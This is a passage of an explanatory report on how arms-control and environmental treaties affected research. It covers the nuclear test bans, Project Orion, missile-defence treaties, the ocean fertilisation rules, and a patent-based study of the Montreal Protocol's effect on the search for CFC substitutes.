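Some work did become harder. Nobody could still study how a nuclear blast in space affects satellites and radio, as the United States had done in 1962. Very large bombs were also awkward to test underground. But the 150-kiloton limit on tests set in 1974 didn't keep bigger warheads out of the arsenal. The American W88 submarine warhead, which entered service in the late 1980s, has an estimated yield of about 475 kilotons, and its designers had to gain confidence in it from tests less than a third as powerful.

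### Project Orion

The best candidate for a technology that the 1963 treaty ended is a spaceship propelled by nuclear bombs. A group at General Atomic, a company in San Diego, began designing it in 1958. It would have thrown the bombs out behind it and ridden the blasts on shock absorbers. Freeman Dyson, a physicist who had worked on the design, described the project's end in *Death of a Project* (1965).

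The attraction was speed. A rocket's launch weight roughly triples each time the required velocity rises by the speed of its exhaust. That speed is about 4 kilometres per second for chemical rockets and about 8 for rockets heated by a nuclear reactor. Fast journeys between planets require many times that, so the launch weight becomes impractical. Debris from a bomb moves much faster than any rocket exhaust, and it touches the ship too briefly to do more than superficial damage. The team worked out a detailed design for carrying eight people and 100 tons to Mars and back.

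Orion cost $10 million over seven years, and the work consisted of physics experiments, tests of components and design studies. Nobody built the ship.

Orion had trouble with sponsors from early on. The Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's office for speculative research, paid for the first contract and dropped the project in 1960. The Air Force took it over, but by law it could fund only military projects, so its officers had to invent military uses for a vehicle meant for exploring planets. Each year they asked the Defense Department for more money to expand the work, and each year Secretary Robert McNamara and his research chief, Harold Brown, saw through the argument and refused. In 1964 the Air Force said it would continue only if NASA, the civilian space agency, made a serious contribution. NASA decided against this in December, and Orion ended in January 1965.

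Dyson blamed four groups for the end of Orion: the Defense Department, NASA's leaders, the promoters of the test-ban treaty, and scientists in general, who took little interest in propulsion. He thought each had good reasons. NASA's leaders depended on public support, and he wrote that any official who thought of Orion would picture a shipload of bombs "wiping out half of Florida". Most of the treaty's promoters had never heard of the project.

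Much later he gave the treaty a larger role in ending Orion. In an interview with Retro Report, a documentary producer, he recalled testifying to the Senate in favour of ratification, "which meant death to Orion". He was right about the law, because the treaty banned nuclear explosions in the air and in space, where the ship would have flown. Underground explosions could have tested the materials but not the vehicle.

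The dates fit his earlier account better. Orion's first sponsor had left three years before the treaty, and its second could not justify enlarging it. NASA awarded its first, small contract in 1963, the year of the treaty, and then took more than a year to decide. A working system would have cost a few billion dollars, at a time when NASA was already paying for the Moon landings. Orion would probably have run out of money at about the same time without the treaty. But the treaty meant that any later sponsor would have had to persuade its parties to amend it, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, added another obstacle. So the 1963 treaty probably does more to explain why nobody has revived Orion in the sixty years since than to explain the 1964 decision, although it also made nuclear explosions less respectable just when NASA was choosing.

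Dyson called the ending the first time in modern history that politics had suppressed a major expansion of human technology. He conceded that many readers would approve of the precedent.

### The 1996 ban and warhead design

Most of the nuclear powers stopped testing before they agreed to a complete ban. The Soviet Union last tested in October 1990, Britain in November 1991 and the United States in September 1992, when Congress imposed a moratorium. France and China continued until 1996, the year the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature. India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have never signed the treaty, have carried out all ten tests since then.

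The sequence is another instance of the selection problem, because the Cold War had ended and the Soviet Union and the United States had already carried out over 1,700 tests between them. France is the best evidence that the prospect of a treaty changed what a state did. The approaching ban led its government to run a final series of six tests in 1995 and 1996, which it used to validate what it called a "robust warhead", a simpler, more conservative design that its engineers could later build without further explosions. France then dismantled its test site.

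The treaty still allows a great deal of research. The National Research Council lists computer modelling, experiments with powerful lasers that fuse small amounts of fuel, work on the properties of plutonium, and "subcritical" experiments, in which scientists compress fissile material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The council concludes that the treaty prevents a country from confidently deploying weapons outside the range of designs it has already tested. In the past, the nuclear powers set off several devices before they trusted a new type.

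American weapons designers told Congress much the same in the 1990s. Bruce Tarter, who directed the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, doubted that anyone could certify an entirely new warhead without tests, but thought modified versions of old ones might be possible. Paul Robinson of Sandia, another weapons laboratory, said that the treaty in practice limited the country to concepts it had already tried, but that many of those could serve new military purposes. Péczeli and Goodwin (2020) collected these answers in *Technical Issues in the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Ratification Debate* and compared them with what happened over the next twenty years.

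In 1993 the Clinton administration started a large research programme called stockpile stewardship. Its scientists implode mock warheads and photograph them with X-rays, recreate some of the conditions of a nuclear explosion with lasers, and run simulations that they check against the records of 1,054 old tests. Péczeli and Goodwin describe a physics problem in nuclear weapons that a younger designer resolved with these tools, so nobody will need a nuclear test to measure it again. Ernest Moniz, then energy secretary, reported in 2015 that the laboratory directors understood how the weapons work much better than their predecessors had in the testing years.

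Bruce Goodwin ran Livermore's weapons programme for twelve years, so he was partly judging his own work. But the National Research Council had reached a similar conclusion in 2012, and the government's spending is further evidence that physicists' knowledge of nuclear weapons grew under the ban. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) records that the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of American warheads, asked for $4.2 billion for this kind of research in 2026, $1.1 billion more than the year before. The United States had also carried out 34 subcritical experiments by May 2024.

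The effect on new designs is harder to isolate. In the mid-2000s the laboratories proposed the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a new design based closely on earlier tests, and the Pentagon and the weapons agency expressed confidence that it would not need testing. Congress refused to pay for it, so the obstacle was political. The navy now plans a new warhead, the W93, for the 2030s, and its designers are again using only nuclear components that past tests cover. A weapon unrelated to those tests would be much harder to certify, but there is little sign that the American military wants one.

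The ban constrains new nuclear states more than established ones. A state can build a crude fission bomb without testing, as the National Research Council notes, but not a reliable compact thermonuclear warhead. The ban also favours the states that tested most. China stopped at 45 tests, less than a twentieth of the American total. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, argued in November 2025 that renewed American testing would help Russia and China catch up.

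### How small a test can escape notice

The National Research Council calculated from 2007 figures that the main seismic stations in the treaty's monitoring network had a 90 percent chance of detecting a 90-ton explosion in favourable hard rock in Asia, Europe and North Africa. A country testing secretly would have to limit the explosion to about 35 tons to have a 90 percent chance of escaping detection. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15,000 tons.

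Cheating gets riskier with each test. A new design normally needs several, and a state that has a 90 percent chance of hiding one test has an 81 percent chance of hiding two and a 73 percent chance of hiding three. Setting off the device in a large underground cavity muffles the signal, but few experiments have measured by how much, so a cautious state would have to assume that it works badly.

Hecker has said that most new designs could be adequately tested at between one and ten kilotons, far above the detection limit. Schneider (2025), in *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing*, quotes him to argue that cheating is worthwhile, because a muffled explosion of that size might escape notice. Schneider also cites a report that tests below 500 tons would let designers study how the fusion gas that boosts a warhead's first stage ignites. If that is right, a muffled test of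 a few hundred tons could be both useful and hard to identify. The National Research Council found no significant advantage in tests below one ton.

This technical question became political in 2025. On 30 October President Trump announced that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Three days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the plans were for "non-critical explosions". *Resumed U.S. Nuclear Testing?*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, takes this to mean the subcritical experiments already under way.

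In February 2026 the State Department's arms-control chief, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and preparing others with yields of hundreds of tons (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). American officials put the yield of the 2020 explosion at 10 tons. That is well below what the network could reliably have recorded, and the treaty organisation and independent seismologists have called the data inconclusive. China denies the charge. Short-notice inspections under the treaty might settle such a dispute, but they will not be available until the treaty enters into force.

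The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can enter into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. Nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the Russian business daily Kommersant, counted 179 ratifications in September 2026, so nearly every state without nuclear weapons has joined.

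An internal American plan from February 2026 called for carrying out the president's directive on testing before the end of 2028, according to *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Kimball, 2026). Daryl Kimball directs the Arms Control Association and has campaigned for the treaty for decades. In March, DiNanno said the government was "still assessing" (ExchangeMonitor, *State Department arms control head*, 2026). On 30 September the weapons agency set off a chemical explosion underground in Nevada, which it said will help it detect low-yield nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). In a speech on 9 October, Kimball said no state was openly violating the treaty (Arms Control Association, *The CTBT at 30*, 2026).

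The United States stays ready to conduct a nuclear test within 24 to 36 months of a presidential order. A 2012 study found that complying with safety and environmental rules takes up more of that time than restoring equipment, and that the president could waive those rules in an emergency. A simple explosion might take as little as six months. Returning to regular testing would take much longer, because the weapons agency has maintained the capacity for only one test or a very short series.

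### Missile defence and the meaning of "develop"

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty went further than the nuclear test bans in one respect, because it forbade the superpowers to "develop" mobile and space-based missile defences as well as test them. It allowed each a few fixed defensive sites on land. The two governments also agreed to discuss limits on any future defences based on "other physical principles", such as lasers.

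When President Reagan wanted to research defences in space, his officials re-examined that last provision. In October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty permitted development and testing of systems based on new principles. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, had concluded from the negotiating record that the Soviet side had never clearly accepted a wider ban. Several American negotiators disagreed, as did Senator Sam Nunn, who reviewed the classified record and published a long rebuttal in 1987. His strongest argument was that the Nixon administration had described the wider ban to the Senate when it asked for consent, and that a later president could not change what the Senate had agreed to.

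The administration declared the broad reading legally correct but said it would keep to the narrow one as a matter of policy. Congress enforced this by refusing to fund tests that only the broad reading would allow, and the Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993. In this case the treaty worked largely through American domestic politics, because legislators who disliked the missile-defence programme could use the treaty's text to limit its budget.

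The restriction changed the design of one experiment and delayed other tests. In September 1986 the programme made two spacecraft collide in orbit, but its managers designed the experiment so that the target would not count as a ballistic missile. In October 2001 the Pentagon put off tests in which a ship's radar would have tracked a long-range missile target, because they might have broken the treaty. Within days of withdrawing in June 2002, the United States broke ground on interceptor silos in Alaska. That October a naval radar tracked a long-range target in a flight test for the first time, so this kind of test was delayed by about a year.

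Matthijs Maas, in his Verfassungsblog essay, includes space-based defences among the weapons that the United States gave up partly because of treaty commitments. He names Project Excalibur, an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, and Brilliant Pebbles, a swarm of small interceptors in orbit. Both decisions have other explanations. Physicists tested Excalibur's principle underground in Nevada, which the 1963 treaty allowed, and the results fell short of the early claims. Brilliant Pebbles lost its funding in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The strongest evidence against a large treaty effect is that the United States put no interceptors in orbit for more than two decades after 2002, although no treaty stood in the way. Trump ordered work on them again only in 2025. Cost and technical difficulty held back space-based defences at least as much as the law did.

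The Soviet Union violated the ABM Treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. American satellites spotted it in 1983, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

### The INF Treaty and quick resumption

The INF Treaty's ban on ground-launched missiles began at a range of 500 kilometres. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 and watched each other do it. The treaty did not cover the same missiles on ships or aircraft, and it did not restrict design work.

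In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a forbidden cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Daniel Coats, then director of national intelligence, described the alleged method in November 2018. The treaty allowed a state to fly a missile beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed test launcher if it intended to base the missile at sea or in the air. Coats said Russia had flown the 9M729 a long way from a fixed launcher and then a shorter distance from a mobile one. By his account, each test looked permissible alone, but together they let Russia test a weapon that the treaty prohibited.

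Russia denied this and gave the missile's maximum range as 480 kilometres. NATO governments endorsed the American charge, but the evidence behind it remains secret. Russia also complained that the American missile-defence base in Romania used launchers that could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. Washington called this baseless, but the complaint became more plausible after an American test in August 2019 used a launcher of the same family.

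That December, the United States also flew a type of ballistic missile that the treaty had banned. In late 2017, while the treaty was still in force, Congress had authorised $58 million, partly for research on a new ground-launched missile. The research was legal because the treaty banned production and flight tests but did not mention studies. Engineers had already done much of the preparation by the time the treaty ended.

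The United States could resume test flights quickly because they used existing parts, but fielding a weapon took longer. The American army received its first battery of the new launchers only at the end of 2022 and first sent one abroad, to the Philippines, in April 2024. The treaty therefore delayed the fielding of an American weapon by several years, although the country lost almost no knowledge.

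How fast a state can resume a banned activity seems to depend on how closely the permitted work resembled it. Navies and air forces kept firing cruise missiles throughout the INF Treaty, which banned only ground-launched ones. A nuclear explosion has no lawful equivalent, so American planners allow two to three years to prepare for one. The Soviet test series of 1961 was an exception because Moscow could prepare in secret, as the informal moratorium did not stop it from digging shafts and preparing devices.

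### Ocean fertilisation

Ocean fertilisation also has to be tested in the open. Large areas of the Southern Ocean and the Pacific have plenty of nitrogen and phosphorus but few plankton, and around 1990 the American oceanographer John Martin argued that they lacked iron. If he was right, a ship could spread dissolved iron, plankton would bloom and absorb carbon dioxide, and some would sink and take the carbon with them. Experiments in bottles on a ship's deck can show that iron makes plankton grow, but the only way to find out how much carbon reaches deep water, where it would stay for centuries, is to fertilise a patch of ocean.

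Scientists carried out twelve such experiments between 1993 and 2004. They did one each in 1993, 1995, 1999, 2000 and 2001, three in 2002 and four in 2004. After a gap of more than four years, they did one more early in 2009.

Countries adopted the international rules during the gap. Companies had begun planning to fertilise the ocean and sell carbon credits, and one of them, Planktos, announced in 2007 that it would spread iron near the Galápagos. In October 2008 the parties to the London Convention and its newer Protocol, which regulate dumping at sea, passed their resolution exempting "legitimate scientific research", and in 2010 they agreed how to decide what qualifies. A project must answer a scientific question, pass peer review, publish its results and bring nobody direct financial gain, and its organisers must assess the harm it could do. The 2013 amendment, which would require a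 permit, takes effect only once two-thirds of the Protocol's parties have accepted it. By 2025 about half a dozen of more than fifty had done so.

LOHAFEX, a German and Indian expedition, was the first project to face the new rules. Its ship was already heading to the Southern Ocean in January 2009 when Germany's environment ministry objected. Members of another treaty, the Convention on Biological Diversity, had asked governments in 2008 to permit only small studies in coastal waters, and this one was far out at sea. The research ministry halted the work, commissioned reviews and let it proceed after about two weeks. The bloom grew, but small animals ate most of it and little carbon sank.

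The experiments had stopped four years before the 2008 resolution, so the London rules cannot have stopped them. One possible explanation is that the scientists had answered their first question. The twelve experiments established that iron limits plankton growth in those waters. The next question, how much carbon stays in the deep ocean, requires larger patches, longer voyages and more money. Results on that question were also discouraging. In one of the 2004 experiments at least half of the bloom's mass sank below 1,000 metres, but most of the other experiments found little deep sinking or ended too soon to tell.

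Public hostility may also help explain the pause in ocean fertilisation experiments. AI Impacts attributes the lack of geoengineering experiments in general to opposition from scientists and environmental groups, and environmental campaigners had fought both Planktos and LOHAFEX. The effects of the rules and the hostility are hard to separate. After 2009, a scientist who proposed an experiment faced both a permit process and a likely campaign, and would remember that the LOHAFEX ship had to wait at sea for its own government's decision. A funding agency could easily find a less troublesome project. The rules exempted research and did not start the pause, but they may well have lengthened it. No expedition after LOHAFEX tested whether a government would readily grant a permit.

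The clearest breach came in July 2012, when a company owned by the Haida village of Old Massett, in British Columbia, spread about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate in the Pacific, hoping to revive salmon stocks and sell carbon credits. Satellites recorded a large plankton bloom that summer, but the public learned about the iron only in October, from the press. Satellites can detect the bloom from an ocean test, but plankton also bloom naturally, so a bloom alone doesn't show that a test took place.

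Interest in ocean fertilisation has returned since about 2021, when the United States' National Academies recommended new research on using the ocean to remove carbon dioxide. In 2024 a group of oceanographers led by Ken Buesseler of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution proposed trials in the north-east Pacific, covering up to 10,000 square kilometres and perhaps starting in 2026, with much longer monitoring than in the earlier experiments. The group would need to raise the money and obtain a permit under existing American law on dumping at sea.

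## Closing a market: ozone-depleting substances

The London rules bar anyone from profiting directly from an ocean fertilisation experiment, but there was barely a market for ocean fertilisation. The market for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) was very large. When states agreed to restrict CFCs in 1987, companies had been selling them for more than half a century to makers of refrigerators, spray cans, foam and electronics. The Montreal Protocol ended nearly all of that trade but did not restrict laboratories. Few agreements have done more to end the deployment of a technology, but the protocol's effect on research is less obvious.

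### CFCs and the 1974 warning

CFCs contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They don't burn, poison people or corrode metal. Manufacturers first used them commercially in 1928 as refrigerator coolants, replacing toxic or flammable fluids. They were cheap, and their use spread to air conditioning, insulating foam, aerosol sprays and solvents for cleaning microchips.

These substances do harm because they are so stable. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom can then destroy thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields the ground from most ultraviolet light. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described this possibility in 1974. A thinner ozone layer would cause more skin cancer and cataracts.

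Several governments acted on their own to restrict the use of CFCs that was easiest to replace. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978, and Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries took similar steps. These measures cost little because people could use pump sprays and roll-on deodorants instead. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed freezing the remaining uses, but industry blocked the proposal.

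According to Dugoua's *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (2023), a few manufacturers started research programmes on CFC substitutes in the late 1970s and ended them around 1981. They had estimated that substitutes would cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and saw little sign that governments would force anyone to switch.

In 1985 scientists reported that ozone was disappearing over Antarctica every spring. They did not firmly establish that CFCs were the cause until March 1988, six months after diplomats signed the protocol. The chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, later wrote that the outcome was uncertain until the last minute. President Reagan, who had had skin cancer, unexpectedly overruled his officials, and the presidency of the European Community passed from Britain, the main European opponent, at a convenient time for the negotiations.

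### How the protocol works

The original 1987 limits in the Montreal Protocol were modest. Richer countries had to freeze their production and consumption of five CFCs, then halve both by 1998. Members later tightened the limits in stages.

| Year | Meeting | What members agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Montreal | Freeze five CFCs by 1989 and halve them by 1998, from 1986 levels; freeze three halons (fire-fighting chemicals) by 1992 |
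| 1990 | London | End production of these CFCs and halons by 2000; add ten more CFCs and two solvents; set up a fund for poorer countries |
| 1992 | Copenhagen | End CFC production in richer countries by 1996; add HCFCs, one family of substitutes |
| 2016 | Kigali | Phase down HFCs, another family of substitutes |

The limits were easier to tighten because members can lower them for any chemical already on the list by a two-thirds vote, and the new limit binds every member without another round of ratification. Adding a chemical requires a formal amendment, which each state must ratify.

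The protocol also barred members from trading the listed chemicals with countries that stayed out, or importing products from them that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. It threatened to ban goods made with CFCs as well, even if the goods contained none. These rules kept non-members from becoming havens for CFC factories, which would have had few customers. They also kept non-members from benefiting from a repaired ozone layer while underselling the countries that had paid for the repair. Economists give these sanctions much of the credit for the protocol's near-universal membership, and pooled comparisons of many treaties also suggest that enforcement matters.

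Poorer countries had contributed little to the damage and would have had to buy replacements from the firms that had caused it. The protocol gave them ten extra years to comply. From 1990 the Multilateral Fund, which richer members pay for, covered the added cost of new equipment and training. Only countries that joined got this money and access to the market.

World production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80 percent within a decade. According to the scientific assessment quoted in IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. IGSD campaigns for the protocol, but the dates come from the World Meteorological Organization and other public bodies.

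### Measuring the effect on research

Benedick believed that the protocol set off a great search for substitutes. Others believed that substitutes already existed and made the protocol possible. Dugoua, an economist at the London School of Economics, was the first to test these accounts quantitatively. Dugoua (2025), published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*, concludes that the protocol increased both scientific research and innovation on alternatives. The 2023 working paper describes the methods and results in detail.

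Chemists already knew roughly what kind of molecule could replace a CFC. It needed a similar structure with less chlorine. Replacing one of the two chlorine atoms in CFC-12 with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32. Hydrogen makes the molecule break down sooner, so less of it reaches the stratosphere, and HFCs contain no chlorine. Dugoua listed 14 such molecules, twelve from an industry report of December 1988 and two from histories of the negotiations.

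She then searched the text of about 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million scientific articles for every name of each molecule (HCFC-22 has 39 other names). She found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles that mentioned at least one of the molecules. Few dated from before 1987, and the numbers had been flat until then.

A rise after 1987 could have had other causes, such as a general boom in chemical research, so Dugoua compared CFC substitutes with molecules that the treaty did not affect. She used hazardous air pollutants, substances such as benzene and formaldehyde that American law regulates because they harm health. Like CFC substitutes, they have many industrial uses, but they are unrelated to ozone depletion. She removed three that firms had proposed as CFC substitutes and ended the comparison in 1992 for patents and 1995 for articles, before new American rules on these pollutants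 could distort it.

Her first method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group that the treaty affected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that patents per substitute rose from 5 a year to 30, while patents per pollutant rose from 6 to 10. The estimated effect of the treaty is then 25 minus 4, or 21 patents per substitute a year, which is 420 percent of the original 5. This estimate is valid only if patents in the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the treaty. To make that more plausible, Dugoua chose the 28 pollutants whose earlier trends were closest to those of the substitutes. She also adjusted for the vocabulary of the documents, as a rough measure of the industries that used each molecule.

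With the real data, the method gives about 21 extra patents a year for each substitute, an increase of almost 400 percent over the earlier average of 5.4. The number of articles rose by more than 500 percent. The increase becomes statistically significant in 1989 for patents and in 1990 for articles.

The second method, synthetic control, treats the 14 substitutes as a single unit and compares them with a mixture of other pollutants. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that before the treaty 60 patents a year mentioned any substitute, 40 mentioned pollutant A and 80 mentioned pollutant B. An equal mixture of A and B also gives 60, so it can serve as the comparison. If A then rises to 50 and B to 90, the mixture predicts 70 for the substitutes. If they actually reach 150, the treaty's estimated effect is the difference, 80 patents a year. The real procedure matches the mixture to the substitutes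 over many years, and on vocabulary as well as patent counts. Dugoua then repeated it for each pollutant, as if the treaty had covered that one, to see how often chance alone produced so large a gap.

This method gives 84 extra patents a year, a rise of about 135 percent, and 49 extra articles, a rise of about 180 percent. The effect on articles becomes significant only in 1992.

The first method implies 294 extra patents a year (21 for each of 14 molecules), three and a half times the 84 from synthetic control. Part of the gap comes from double counting, because the first method counts a patent once for each substitute it mentions. But the 3,270 patents produce 5,999 such counts, fewer than two each on average, so double counting probably explains only about half of the difference. The rest presumably reflects the choice of comparison molecules. The lower estimate is safer and is still a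 large increase.

Patents also capture only part of the change, because firms seldom patented recycling, leak prevention or methods that don't use a similar chemical. According to C2ES (2015), a report from a Washington climate policy group, these solutions replaced up to 85 percent of ozone-depleting substances.

### Were the substitutes already waiting?

Newspapers and some scholars have attributed the protocol's success to substitutes that were already available, an explanation the sociologist Reiner Grundmann called "the most pervasive and most widespread myth surrounding the Montreal Protocol". In an earlier version of her study, *International Environmental Agreements and Directed Technological Change* (2018), Dugoua reports that he traced the belief to a 1970s quarrel over Concorde. Americans had objected that the aircraft would damage the ozone layer, and Europeans suspected a commercial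 motive. When Americans later called for limits on CFCs, European manufacturers readily assumed that their American rivals had a secret replacement.

Dugoua counted patents month by month and found a gradual climb, with no spike in late 1987. If firms had been holding back finished inventions, they should have rushed to patent them then, because the treaty had just created a market and several competitors were working on the same few molecules. Of the 566 firms that patented work on the substitutes after 1987, 87 percent had never done so before, and these newcomers obtained 43 percent of the patents.

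The rise was steepest for the molecules that could replace CFCs with the fewest changes to equipment. Patents mentioning HFC-134a, which later became the standard coolant in car air conditioners, rose from about one a year to about 30. Chemists had known of most of these molecules for decades, but they lacked evidence on their toxicity, an affordable way to make them in bulk, and equipment and lubricants that worked with them. In the terms used here, researchers had found the molecules, but hardly anyone had paid for development.

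This evidence rules out a stock of finished products but not a head start. Within weeks of the signing, DuPont and Allied, the two firms that patented most, filed some applications that other inventors later cited heavily. Rabe (2026), in *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking*, goes further, saying that some large firms, including American ones, were already developing and patenting the next generation of chemicals and saw an advantage in a treaty. The low patent counts before 1987 suggest that any such lead was small, though even a small lead may have persuaded a company to support the treaty if it expected its rivals to lag.

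The American aerosol ban is a natural comparison because it restricted CFCs without a treaty. The numbers of patents and articles on the 14 substitutes stayed low after 1978, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because pump sprays could replace the banned aerosols, while the 14 substitutes were meant for refrigeration, foams and solvents. The programmes that firms closed around 1981 are better evidence, because they concerned the relevant chemicals and ended when the prospect of regulation faded.

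The treaty's effect is harder to separate from that of the science. The ozone hole became famous between 1985 and 1988. Scientists confirmed its cause in March 1988, and a few days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The treaty had been signed only six months before the finding, so their effects can't be separated in annual figures. To check whether consumers had driven the research, Dugoua looked at six substitutes with uses that shoppers never see, such as industrial chillers. Patents rose sharply for almost all of these too.

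That makes consumer pressure an unlikely explanation, but governments also knew about the science. An environmental group's lawsuit had already obliged the EPA to decide whether to regulate CFCs further, so the United States might have acted without a treaty. In 2018 Dugoua proposed a sharper test using carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, two solvents that scientists knew damaged ozone but negotiators left out of the treaty until 1990. If research on replacements for them had risen before then, the cause would probably have been the science. The 2023 paper relies on the consumer comparison instead.

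The estimates also cover everything that followed the signing, including ratification, the 1990 and 1992 meetings and national laws such as the American Clean Air Act amendments of 1990. They compare this whole effort with a world in which countries did little on their own. International regulation of CFCs therefore likely caused most of the increase in research on substitutes. The 1987 text alone probably caused less, but unlike national laws, it gave a firm that invested in a more expensive chemical reason to expect that its foreign competitors would have to do the same.

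### Barrett's theory of cheap agreements

In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett modelled agreements on shared environmental problems and found that an agreement will attract many countries only when there is little to gain from it. An increase in research caused by a treaty contradicts this well-known prediction.

The first difficulty is free-riding. In an invented example, ten countries can each cut pollution by one unit at a cost of 1.5, and each cut is worth 1 to every country. A country that cuts alone pays 1.5 to gain 1, so it won't. If all ten cut, each pays 1.5 and gains 10. But each would do better by letting the other nine cut, and no world government exists to make it do its share. If the cost were 0.9, every country would cut without a treaty, so a treaty would attract every country without reducing pollution any further.

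Barrett found that cooperation is hardest to sustain where both the costs and the benefits of cutting emissions are high, which is where it would help most. He used the Montreal Protocol as an example of the easy case. A 1987 EPA study supports him, estimating that the benefits to the United States, mostly cancers avoided, would far exceed the cost to industry. Barrett's finding is close to the argument of Downs and colleagues that states prefer shallow treaties.

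Dugoua accepts that the 1987 targets were modest, because they matched what industry thought it could achieve. She argues that Barrett's model leaves out learning. In it, the cost of cutting pollution stays the same over time, whereas firms that have to cut find cheaper ways to do it. Dugoua (2021), another version of the study, puts this in a formula:

cost now = previous cost × (1 − r)^q

Here q is the amount of pollution that countries cut in the previous period, and r is the learning rate. If the learning rate is 5 percent and the threat of trade sanctions gets the same ten countries to cut ten units, the cost of the next unit falls from 1.5 to about 0.9. That is less than the benefit of 1 to the country that makes the cut, so a country would now make a reduction that none would have made alone before. On this account, the 1987 agreement, which was cheap, lowered costs enough to make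 the more expensive agreements of 1990 and 1992 affordable.

The timing fits this account only partly. In June 1990, when members agreed to end CFC production, the measured rise in patents was barely a year old and the rise in articles was just beginning. Few substitutes were on sale in quantity. By then, the main changes were in what firms and governments expected substitutes to cost and in the evidence of harm, which had become much stronger. Learning probably contributed more to the 1992 decision to bring the deadline forward and to compliance afterwards. Barrett later argued that the trade restrictions had solved the enforcement problem, so the protocol is no longer a pure example of his pessimistic result.

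### Did research on CFCs themselves fall?

Dugoua's study concentrates on substitutes, but in the 2018 version she also counted documents that mention the chemicals the protocol restricted. One group was the five CFCs and three halons that the 1987 text covered, and the other was the twelve chemicals that members added in 1990.

In the first group, the average yearly number of patents was about 19 percent higher after 1987 than before, and the number of articles was about 69 percent higher. Documents on the comparison pollutants increased almost as much, and once Dugoua accounted for that, neither of the first group's increases was statistically significant. In the second group, patents did not change significantly relative to the comparison pollutants, and articles fell by about 22 percent after 1990. Using synthetic control, she found almost no significant effects for either group, and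 the match for the second was too poor to trust. She concludes that the treaty caused neither a large decrease nor a large increase.

She gives two reasons to expect a mixed result. Firms had less reason to look for new uses of a chemical that was being phased out, but more reason to learn how to recycle it, use less of it and keep it from leaking. Counting documents by name also complicates the result, because a patent for a new coolant will often name the CFC it replaces, and an article on ozone loss will name the CFC responsible. The counts can therefore stay level even if nobody is trying to improve CFCs any more. They show that scientists went on studying the molecules, but not whether work on new CFC products dwindled, as it very probably did.

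Industry also kept the ability to make CFCs after the consumer market closed. The protocol lets factories produce them as raw material for other chemicals, as long as they are entirely used up. One method of making HFC-134a requires CFC-113 or CFC-114. Bourguet and Lickley (2024), in *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product*, inferred from atmospheric measurements that production of CFC-113 for this purpose roughly doubled between 2004 and 2019, to about 240,000 tonnes a year.

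### The CFC-11 violation

CFC-11 was used mainly in insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, and the protocol required poorer countries to stop by 2010. Old foam leaks the gas for decades, so scientists expected emissions to decline slowly. In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the American agency NOAA reported in *Nature* that concentrations in the air had fallen only half as fast since 2012 as before. The simplest explanation was that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes and that somebody was making CFC-11 again.

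The global measurements suggested that the source was in eastern Asia. That summer, campaigners who contacted Chinese foam makers learned that many were using CFC-11 because it worked well and was cheaper than the legal alternative, usually HCFC-141b. HCFC-141b, one of Dugoua's 14 substitutes, was becoming scarcer because the protocol was phasing it out as well.

In 2019 a second team, led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol, traced much of the gas to its source. Stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma take frequent air samples, and the team ran weather models backwards to find where polluted air had come from. They estimated that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The increase came mostly from Shandong and Hebei provinces and accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global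 rise.

The Chinese government at first disputed the scale of the problem, but it later inspected foam factories across the country, closed illegal plants and prosecuted some of their operators. Global emissions fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019, and emissions from eastern China returned to their earlier level. The violation had lasted about six years and probably delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly.

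Detection worked because the banned product ends up in the air and stays there for about fifty years. No inspector had to enter a factory, and the protocol's reporting system, which relies on what governments declare, had detected nothing. Detection also depended on luck, since monitoring stations happened to be downwind of Shandong and many other industrial regions have none nearby. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *F Gases at the Fenceline* (2023), a campaign group's report, cites the case as evidence that the protocol's monitoring and enforcement need improving.

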